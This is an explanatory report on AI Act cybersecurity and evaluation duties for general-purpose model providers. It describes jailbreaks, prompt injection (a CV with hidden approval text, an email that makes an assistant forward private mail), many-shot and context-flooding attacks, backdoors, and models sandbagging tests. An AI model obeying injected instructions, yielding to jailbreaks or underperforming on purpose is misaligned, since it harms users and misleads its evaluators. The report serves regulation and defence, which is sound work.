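# Cybersecurity and model-evaluation duties for providers of general-purpose AI, and attacks made through the prompt

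## How general-purpose models are used, protected and attacked

A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that develop these models and market them under their own names are called providers. Regulators, above all the European Union through its AI Act, require providers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the large-scale risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

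Some attacks are ordinary computer crime, such as breaking into a server and copying files. Others, called front-door attacks, use the model's normal input. The attacker types a message into the chat box, or plants text on a web page that the model will later read, and the text makes the model misbehave.

### From training to service

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in successive layers. Software turns the input into numbers, combines them with the weights of the first layer, passes the result to the next layer, and continues until the last layer produces an output. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that a provider usually starts with random weights. In pre-training, it adjusts them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text,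 much of it from the internet. Given "four score and seven", for example, the model should come to favour "years". Rescorla puts the cost of initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

A pre-trained model continues text. To turn it into a useful product, the provider fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sets out the usual sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The model first learns to imitate good answers that people have supplied. People then compare alternative outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the provider trains the main model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Refusals of harmful requests come largely from this stage. The provider chooses what counts as good behaviour, and some providers publish their rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and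 beneficial AI*, from October 2026, presents the latest version of that company's rules. Fine-tuning may leave a dangerous ability in place and only train the model not to use it, and NIST warns that attackers can try to bring such abilities back.

Providers release models in two ways. With a closed model, the provider keeps the weights secret on machines it controls and offers access through a chat app or an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends text to the model and gets text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. All of the most capable models were closed when Rescorla wrote in July 2026. Closed access lets the provider inspect each request, block some and ban a customer. Once the weights are out, the provider loses these controls. Anyone with a copy can run the model without filters and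 fine-tune away its refusals at very little cost compared with the original training.

Much of the text that reaches a closed model comes from products that other firms have built on the API. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application sends with the user's input. The application may also fetch relevant documents and add them to the input (retrieval-augmented generation). If the developer gives the model tools, it becomes an agent. In Rescorla's example, a user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob. The model outputs a structured request to check their calendars, a wrapper program runs the check and returns the result to the model without notifying the user, and the model then requests that the invitation be sent.

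### What the model receives in one call

NIST illustrates retrieval with a chatbot that answers questions about company accounts. The system prompt instructs the model to act as a helpful financial assistant and be concise. The user asks for ACME's net income in the first quarter of 2020, and the model answers $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier. The user then asks about operating cash flow. The application searches its database, finds an announcement of ACME's results and a financial statement to 31 March 2020, and adds both to the input. The model therefore receives the user's short question together with the system prompt, the earlier conversation and two documents that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

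The model receives all of this as a single string. OpenAI (2025) published the exact format for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, so anyone can see this step, which chat apps normally hide. The software writes the messages out one after another. Each message has an opening marker, a short header giving its author's role (system, developer, user, assistant or the name of a tool), a second marker before the content, and a third marker at the end. The string ends with an opened but empty assistant message, which the model then fills in.

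The software then splits the string into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. In a sample sequence from OpenAI, 4827 stands for "What", 382 for "is" and 17 for the digit 2. The markers that open and close a message are also tokens, numbered 200006 and 200007. The ACME conversation becomes one long list of whole numbers that contains the developer's instructions, the customer's question and a stranger's press release. The model uses that list to compute which token is likely to come next, appends one, and repeats. When the customer asks another question, the application sends the conversation again with the new answer included.

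The role labels have some effect on which instructions a model follows. According to OpenAI, when instructions conflict, gpt-oss prioritizes them by role in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool output. (What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message.) But the model learned this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism guarantees it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

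The amount of text a model can take into account at once is also limited. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens. The system prompt, the retrieved documents, the user's message and the model's own answer all count toward it, according to *Context window overflow*, a post on the security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Some models now accept a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

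### Routes of attack

An attacker who wants the model itself tries to steal its weights. The methods are the same as in any serious intrusion, such as exploiting a flaw in the provider's software, compromising a supplier or using an employee with access. Weights are an unusual target because a single set of files contains the result of the whole training run, and the provider cannot recall a stolen copy.

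Other attackers tamper with the training data. Providers scrape text from so many places that nobody can check it all, and some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. NIST describes how an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and put new content there for the next download. Poisoned data can plant a backdoor, so that a certain word or phrase in a prompt switches off the model's refusals. A developer who builds on someone else's model also risks inheriting a backdoor that its maker planted before release. Researchers have found backdoors that survived later fine-tuning and safety training.

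Attacks made through the prompt require much less of the attacker. NIST classifies attackers by what they control, and these attackers need only query access, which every customer has, or control over a resource that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. They don't need a password and don't have to break into the provider's network.

In model extraction, the attacker sends ordinary queries through the API but uses the answers to work out facts about the model's weights. According to NIST, Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover one layer of production models and a previously secret dimension of their design. This is far less than a working copy of a model.

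### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most attacks that use a model's input to get around its rules are called either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its provider trained or set it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. It is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model reads.

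| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | What it overrides | Who typically suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The provider's restrictions | Third parties, if the output helps someone do harm |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer's instructions | The developer, or people whose data the application holds |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, in a document, email or web page | The instructions of the developer or user | Often the user |

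A customer who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it. If the same customer gets a company's support assistant to disclose its system prompt, or to run unauthorised queries on the company's database, that is direct injection. David C illustrates indirect injection with a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter, who did nothing wrong, gets a corrupted shortlist. The more a model is able to do, the more harm an attack can cause. NIST describes an email assistant that reads a hostile message and forwards private mail to the attacker, and raises the possibility of a message that makes each assistant send copies to everyone in the user's address book.

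People use these terms much less consistently than the table does. Willison (2024), the researcher who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. The test is clear, but some attacks fit both terms. Commercial chat products commonly have a system prompt, so one user message can break both the provider's rules and the developer's.

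Official and industry bodies classify these attacks differently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two standard references on security threats, both treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A March 2026 version of the UK government's *AI Insights* misleadingly connects jailbreaking with access to "the model's internal workings", although a jailbreak changes the model's outputs and doesn't give anyone its weights. Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, put system prompt theft in its own category, while NIST treats it as one of the goals a hostile user might have. A buyer who reads that a product stops "prompt injection" therefore has to ask which attacks the seller tested.

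### Prompt stuffing

"Prompt stuffing" has no settled technical definition. Here it loosely means filling a model's input with text, often a lot of it, chosen to make the model disregard its rules. The term can refer to an attempted jailbreak, in which a user pads a prompt to get past a refusal, or an attempted indirect injection, in which an outsider pads a web page. Researchers publish the individual techniques under narrower names.

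In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. The attack works because language models pick up patterns from their input, in this case the pattern of complying. Early versions used about ten examples, but longer context windows made hundreds possible. Providers have responded to the attack. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) found that plain examples no longer worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although the same content in a more abstract framing often did.

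"Flooding the context window" refers to two different attacks that exploit the model's length limit. In the one AWS describes, the input is so long that the earliest tokens, including the developer's system prompt, drop out of the window. This fails on applications that return an error instead of discarding the oldest text. One AWS demonstration presents a table of users' names as leaked data, but names like John Doe and Jane Smith look more like placeholders that the model made up. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) documents the other attack, which was used in a public contest where contestants had to make a model output one exact phrase and nothing more. ChatGPT kept adding words, so one team padded the input with thousands of tokens until only about five were left for the answer.

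A third technique buries the harmful request in long, harmless text. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, had a model generate innocuous material, attached it to a harmful request, and found that the request's position in the prompt affected whether safety training held. The padding contains nothing objectionable for a filter to catch. Length is also a weak warning sign. Rababah and colleagues report that jailbreak prompts are usually about three times as long as ordinary ones, but legitimate prompts, such as requests to summarise a contract, can be just as long.

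### Safety mitigations

Security mitigations guard the weights and the provider's infrastructure against theft, leakage and unauthorised access. Safety mitigations limit harmful behaviour or use of the model, and they are what a front-door attack has to get past. The main ones are these:

- Data filtering takes dangerous material out of the training set before the model can learn from it.
- Unlearning tries to remove a harmful ability after training.
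- Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
- Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them.
- Instruction-hierarchy training teaches the model to put the system prompt above the user's text, and both above retrieved documents.
- Prompt formatting marks off untrusted text, for instance with tags, so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions.
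- Input and output filters, often language models themselves, check requests and answers and block the harmful ones.
- Input limits cap the number of tokens in a request, which bears directly on flooding.
- Monitoring lets the provider notice repeated attempts and close the accounts behind them.
- Permission limits restrict the data and tools within the model's reach, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

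## What the law requires and the reasons it gives

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and it puts extra duties on the providers of the most capable ones. Articles 51 to 55 set out those duties and who owes them. The recitals, numbered paragraphs at the front of the Act, give the lawmakers' reasons. Unlike the articles, they are not strictly binding, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the EU's Court of Justice has treated recitals as highly authoritative. Their status matters for attacks made through the prompt because Article 55 does not mention jailbreaks, and the nearest wording is in a recital.

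### Providers and models within scope

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Offering a model through an API or offering its weights for download counts as placing it on the market.

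Articles 53 and 54 set the basic duties for all providers of general-purpose AI. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and inform the companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU need an authorised representative inside it. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties, but only if their model has no "systemic risk".

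The Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on them. Under Article 51, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model can be classified as posing this risk in two ways. It may have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, or the Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. When deciding on designation, the Commission considers factors such as the number of users and the tools available to the model. An AI Act Service Desk answer on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated.

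A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 52, the provider may argue when it notifies the Commission that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to the FAQ, contesting the classification doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

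### The training threshold

The threshold counts floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications, across the whole of training. It is a total and not a speed. The usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 3.6 times the threshold. With the same number of tokens, a model would reach the threshold at roughly 111 billion parameters.

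This covers only the main training run. Recital 111, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by other models). A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 for the main run therefore can't safely assume it is under the limit.

The threshold counts operations, although the concern is what a model can do. Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Using compute lets providers anticipate reaching the threshold before there is a finished model to test because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, they have to plan a large training run and allocate the computing power in advance.

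Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to training it on another five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safety training will therefore almost never take on a provider's duties, and the original provider has to consider the risk of such removal before release.

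### The four duties

Article 55, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to do four things:

- (a) Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
- (b) Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
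- (c) Keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate.
- (d) Ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure.

None of the four duties sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of testing hours, or names a security standard. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a detailed technical specification drawn up at the Commission's request, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. A provider that met such a standard would be presumed to comply with whatever requirements it covers. A provider that uses neither has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

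The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114* calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", with adversarial testing by the provider or by independent outsiders "as appropriate". The Act therefore encourages outside testing but does not flatly require it. Risk assessment continues after release. One reason, given in Recital 111, is that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once others have started using it.

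### Reasons in the recitals

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 110* lists the harms the lawmakers had in mind. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, disinformation, and harmful bias. A plainer list from the European Commission covers only weapons, large cyberattacks, escape from human control, and the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs.

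Under Recital 110, the size of the risk depends on a model's capabilities and reach. Reach matters because a weakness in one model can appear in every product that uses it, and a firm that rents access through an API cannot retrain the model to remove the weakness. The Act therefore puts duties on the model's provider as well as on the firms that build products with it. For the same reason, Recital 114 applies the provider's duties whether it offers the model on its own or inside a product.

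The law lists misuse among the conditions that influence the risk, along with the model's security, its access to tools, the way the provider releases it and "the potential to remove guardrails". Recital 115 mentions theft and leakage. It doesn't explain how theft could lead to large-scale harm, but a thief who has the weights can run the model without the provider's filters and monitoring.

The recitals give little evidence for the risks they describe. Recital 110 refers to risks that "international approaches have so far identified" as needing attention, but gives no probabilities or cases. The recital is a reasonable basis for requiring providers to look for dangerous abilities, but a much weaker one for concluding that any particular model has them. Article 55 is consistent with this, since the duty to mitigate depends on what the provider's assessment finds.

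### Which duty covers a jailbreak?

Suppose a user uses prompts to get a covered model to give serious help with a biological weapon. If cybersecurity means keeping intruders out of computers, the provider has complied with Article 55(1)(d), because nobody has broken into a server or copied any weights.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* makes that reading difficult. It says that cybersecurity protection against malicious use or attacks should "duly consider", among other things, accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, model theft and "circumvention of safety measures", which in its ordinary sense includes jailbreaks.

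The next sentence of the recital gives some support to a narrower reading. Its examples of protection are securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through security policies and access controls, both cyber and physical. None of these would stop a typed prompt. A provider could argue that the recital is about people who first obtain the weights and then remove the safeguards. That reading is possible but strained, because the recital lists theft and unauthorised access separately. The Commission also seems to take the broader view. Its FAQ describes the cybersecurity duty as protection "to prevent theft, misuse or widespread consequences of malfunction". Jugel, in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a 2025 presentation from the AI Office, states that "Cybersecurity is not just security of IT infrastructure", though most of the slides concern high-risk systems, which the Act regulates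 separately.

Nolte and colleagues reach the same conclusion by mapping the Act's terms onto those of machine-learning research. In that research, non-adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy or unfamiliar, and adversarial robustness is its ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. Nolte and colleagues argue that the Act puts adversarial robustness under "cybersecurity", and they equate the circumvention of safety measures in Recital 115 with jailbreaking.

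Nolte and colleagues base part of their argument on Article 15, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Article 15(5) is much more explicit than Article 55(1)(d), which lists no specific attacks. It requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and it names attacks including poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. Nolte and colleagues infer that the "cyberattacks" of Recital 115 include the ones in Article 15, since both provisions deal with the same kind of weakness.

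The inference is sensible, but Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a jailbreaker is often a paying customer who is allowed to use the model. Arguably, the provider authorised the customer to use the model but not to defeat its safeguards. Even so, the phrase fits indirect prompt injection better, because the attacker in that case is an outsider.

Nolte and colleagues also find that Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be resilient to unintentional errors and faults, while Article 55 has no explicit equivalent for general-purpose models. If a model behaved dangerously on unusual but non-malicious input, that behavior would fall outside the cybersecurity duty. The provider would have to address it only if it amounted to a systemic risk under Article 55(1)(b).

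Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of protection and Article 15 an "appropriate" one, but the two words seem to set the same standard. The French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word in both places, and Recital 115 uses both English words in the same sentence. This is better evidence than the English dictionary, by which, Nolte and colleagues note, "adequate" could mean a bare minimum and "appropriate" something higher. A lower bar for general-purpose models might make sense, though, because nobody can foresee all their uses. In discussing Article 15, Nolte and colleagues argue that an appropriate level cannot mean immunity to every attack, since attackers keep adapting to defences. The same reasoning should hold for "adequate", so a successful jailbreak would not by itself prove a breach of Article 55.

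For the most dangerous jailbreaks, the dispute over the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) changes fairly little, because other duties also apply. Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing, which would make little sense for a language model without attempts to jailbreak it. The duty to act on the results is clearest in Article 55(1)(b), which covers systemic risks arising from a model's use and doesn't depend on what "cybersecurity" means. If the biological-weapons jailbreak caused a serious incident, the provider would also have to report it under Article 55(1)(c).

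How broadly one reads "cybersecurity protection for the model" matters more for smaller harms. In NIST's example, a hostile email gets an assistant to forward private mail. That attack is hardly a systemic risk unless it spreads from user to user, so Article 55(1)(b) may not cover it. Whether the model's provider has any duty under Article 55 to prevent it could then depend on how that phrase is read, which the Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

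### How many providers should the threshold catch?

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter published a statement with the final text in July 2025, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wrote that they had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would owe the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Those estimates count models rather than providers, and one provider can have many models. In March 2025, a European Commission question-and-answer page had put the number of developers at "a handful of companies".

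The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises with each new generation. The compute threshold, however, stays fixed until the Commission changes it, and more companies cross it as computing gets cheaper. The chairs suggested four remedies for this mismatch: raise the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore criteria other than compute, and announce that enforcement will focus on risks specific to the frontier. Article 51(3) already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text as of 27 July 2026.

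There is a case for keeping the threshold low. If a model could give meaningful help with a weapon in 2025, an equally capable model can give the same help in 2027. A threshold that rises with the frontier would release such models from the duties while they were still dangerous. The chairs' position is nonetheless closer to the Act's definition, which refers to risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Their complaint is also partly about workload, since a supervisor with hundreds of models to review will review each one less closely.

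The presumption based on training compute can also miss capable models, because they may need fewer than 10^25 operations as training methods improve. The Commission can still designate these models, but only if it notices them.

### Too vague, or too burdensome?

Article 55 sets out providers' duties in broad terms such as "adequate", "state of the art" and "as appropriate", which offer little practical guidance. Nolte and colleagues say the Act's cybersecurity and robustness requirements are so vague that it is hard to tell engineers what the law expects. They want harmonised standards to supply the detail. But the European standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk systems, according to the Commission, and the EU has since postponed the rules for those systems.

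Another tension in Article 55(1)(a) is that it requires protocols to be both standardised and state of the art. A test must stay unchanged for some time to become a standard, while attackers keep changing their methods. For example, a fixed set of plain many-shot prompts would have missed the abstract variants that succeeded against GPT-5.4.

Defenders of these open-ended duties say the openness is deliberate. The Commission describes the Act's requirements as "result-oriented" and leaves the technical solutions to standards and codes, which are easier to revise than legislation. A statute that listed the required defences in 2024 would already be partly out of date. Lawyers are also used to standards of this kind, and employers have worked under similarly open safety duties for decades. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* draws on the "reasonably practicable" approach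 in safety regulation to propose tests for appropriate mitigation, with controls proportionate to the severity and uncertainty of a risk.

This is a good reply on the wording, but it assumes a supervisor able to judge what is reasonable. The Code's chairs shared this concern. They called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, and urged the Commission to pay technical experts far more than government usually does. Nobody has as much experience with jailbreak resistance as workplace inspectors can draw on when judging whether a machine is safe.

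The strength of the objection about burden depends heavily on which companies the duties cover. In March 2025 the Commission estimated that a training run that reaches the threshold costs tens of millions. For a company spending that much, testing, documentation and security on this scale are a modest addition. They are a greater burden for a smaller firm that reaches the threshold later, when computing is cheaper. Under the Code's principles, smaller providers can comply in simplified ways, and scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Raising the threshold would help such firms more, because the systemic-risk duties would no longer apply to them.

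### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify compliance. The package did not change the duties for general-purpose models. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes that companies should prioritise, and none of them alters Articles 51 to 55.

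Article 56(6) used to let the Commission formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. According to the Omnibus, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so following the Code of Practice is a recognised way for a provider to argue that it complies, but does not guarantee that the argument will succeed. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, a small inconsistency in the drafting.

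The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 is the Act's more detailed cybersecurity provision, so for now only the vaguer one applies. Another amendment makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many products that a provider builds on its own model, which should help when a jailbreak involves both the model and the chat application around it.

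Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable and adequate measures to prevent such output when users can foreseeably and repeatably get it. Those measures must account for foreseeable misuse and correct reported misuse. A provider that leaves open a well-known jailbreak for generating this content therefore risks offering a prohibited product.

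### State laws and the federal accord in the United States

American states have chosen lighter duties that rely mainly on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from the news site The Paypers. The EU's Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline.

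California's statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not count as a frontier model in California. The California statute also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, which addresses theft more plainly than jailbreaks.

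Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Its SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains no comparable requirement, and Recital 114 allows either internal or external testing.

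On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed a voluntary federal agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards appear, it is hard to compare the substance of the accord with that of Article 55. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that falls short of it would not be breaking the law.

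## What evaluation and mitigation involve under the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns the four broad duties of Article 55 into a procedure for providers. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that chapter contains ten commitments. They cover a written policy, testing, and the decision on release, and then monitoring and incident reports for as long as the model is on the market.

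The chapter places jailbreaking under Commitment 5, on safety mitigations. Commitment 6, on cybersecurity, covers only unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model. Signatories therefore have to guard against jailbreaks that create a systemic risk, whatever "cybersecurity" means in Article 55. The dispute over that word matters mainly for providers that do not sign the Code.

### From the Framework to the release decision

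The first document is the Safety and Security Framework, the provider's standing policy on systemic risk. Its core is a set of risk tiers, each describing a level of dangerous capability in measurable terms. The Framework outlines the mitigations the provider would need once a model reaches each tier. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

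The provider must confirm the Framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It reviews the Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a mitigation has become much less effective.

Work on a particular model starts with identifying its risks. Every signatory must assess four "specified" ones:

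- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

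The weapons and cyber risks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, so a provider has to assess what attackers could already do without the model. Besides these four risks, it must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

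The provider then analyses each risk to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It gathers background information from sources such as published research, incident databases and expert interviews, tests the model, and works out the steps by which each scenario could unfold. The estimate can be a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate", so two providers with equally dangerous models can submit estimates that are not comparable.

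To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider compares its findings with the tiers in its Framework and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for the model improving after the assessment, for tests that understated its abilities, and for attackers getting round the mitigations. If any risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment.

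Under Appendix 2, a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no new risk scenarios or known differences that would materially raise the risk. Any model released before the Code's publication can serve as the reference if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This rule is generous because such a model may never have gone through the Code's assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

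### What counts as a proper evaluation

Appendix 3 sets the standard for the tests a provider runs in a full assessment, but not for the lighter, often automated tests run during development. The provider must use methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary defines this as going beyond "best practice", the methods that providers already accept as best, so copying a competitor's tests may not be enough.

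The tests must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the setting where testers obtained it. The glossary's examples include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and keeping test questions out of the training data. Sample size matters a great deal for jailbreaks. If 300 attempts all fail, the true attack success rate could still be 1%, because at that rate 300 straight failures would occur about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

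External validity means that a test result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. A model that breaks into a practice network may fail against a real, monitored one, and a filter that stops last year's jailbreaks may fail against new ones. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, which helps readers judge the result. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. For a closed model, that may require giving the AI Office material that the provider would not publish.

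Testers must also bring out the model's full abilities, which the Code calls elicitation. They must be at least as skilled at this as the misusers in the risk scenario. If those misusers are a well-organised criminal group, having an employee type a few plain questions is not enough. The testers may need to give the model tools, let it work for longer, rewrite the prompts or fine-tune it. They must also test the model the way customers will use it, and minimise the chance that it detects the test and deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging").

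The provider must give its testers suitable access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Some providers have a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Testers can use it to check whether the model could help an attacker at all, separately from whether the safeguards would stop it. Testing only the finished product can leave this unclear, because a product that refuses every dangerous request may be incapable of helping, or may help after a single jailbreak.

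The Code also requires that testers have enough time. Its example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods is at least 20 business days, including time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. Testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. A PhD, three years' relevant work, or having developed a widely used evaluation method would each indicate this.

Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that finds nobody must treat the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Act itself only encourages outside testing. "Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the provider financially,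 operationally or for management, and the provider may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission.

### "Sufficiently robust" without a number

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. It sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of attempts. The only guide to what is sufficient is Commitment 5's purpose of keeping the systemic risk acceptable. The provider defines "acceptable" in its Framework, so in effect it sets its own standard for robustness and has to justify that standard to the AI Office.

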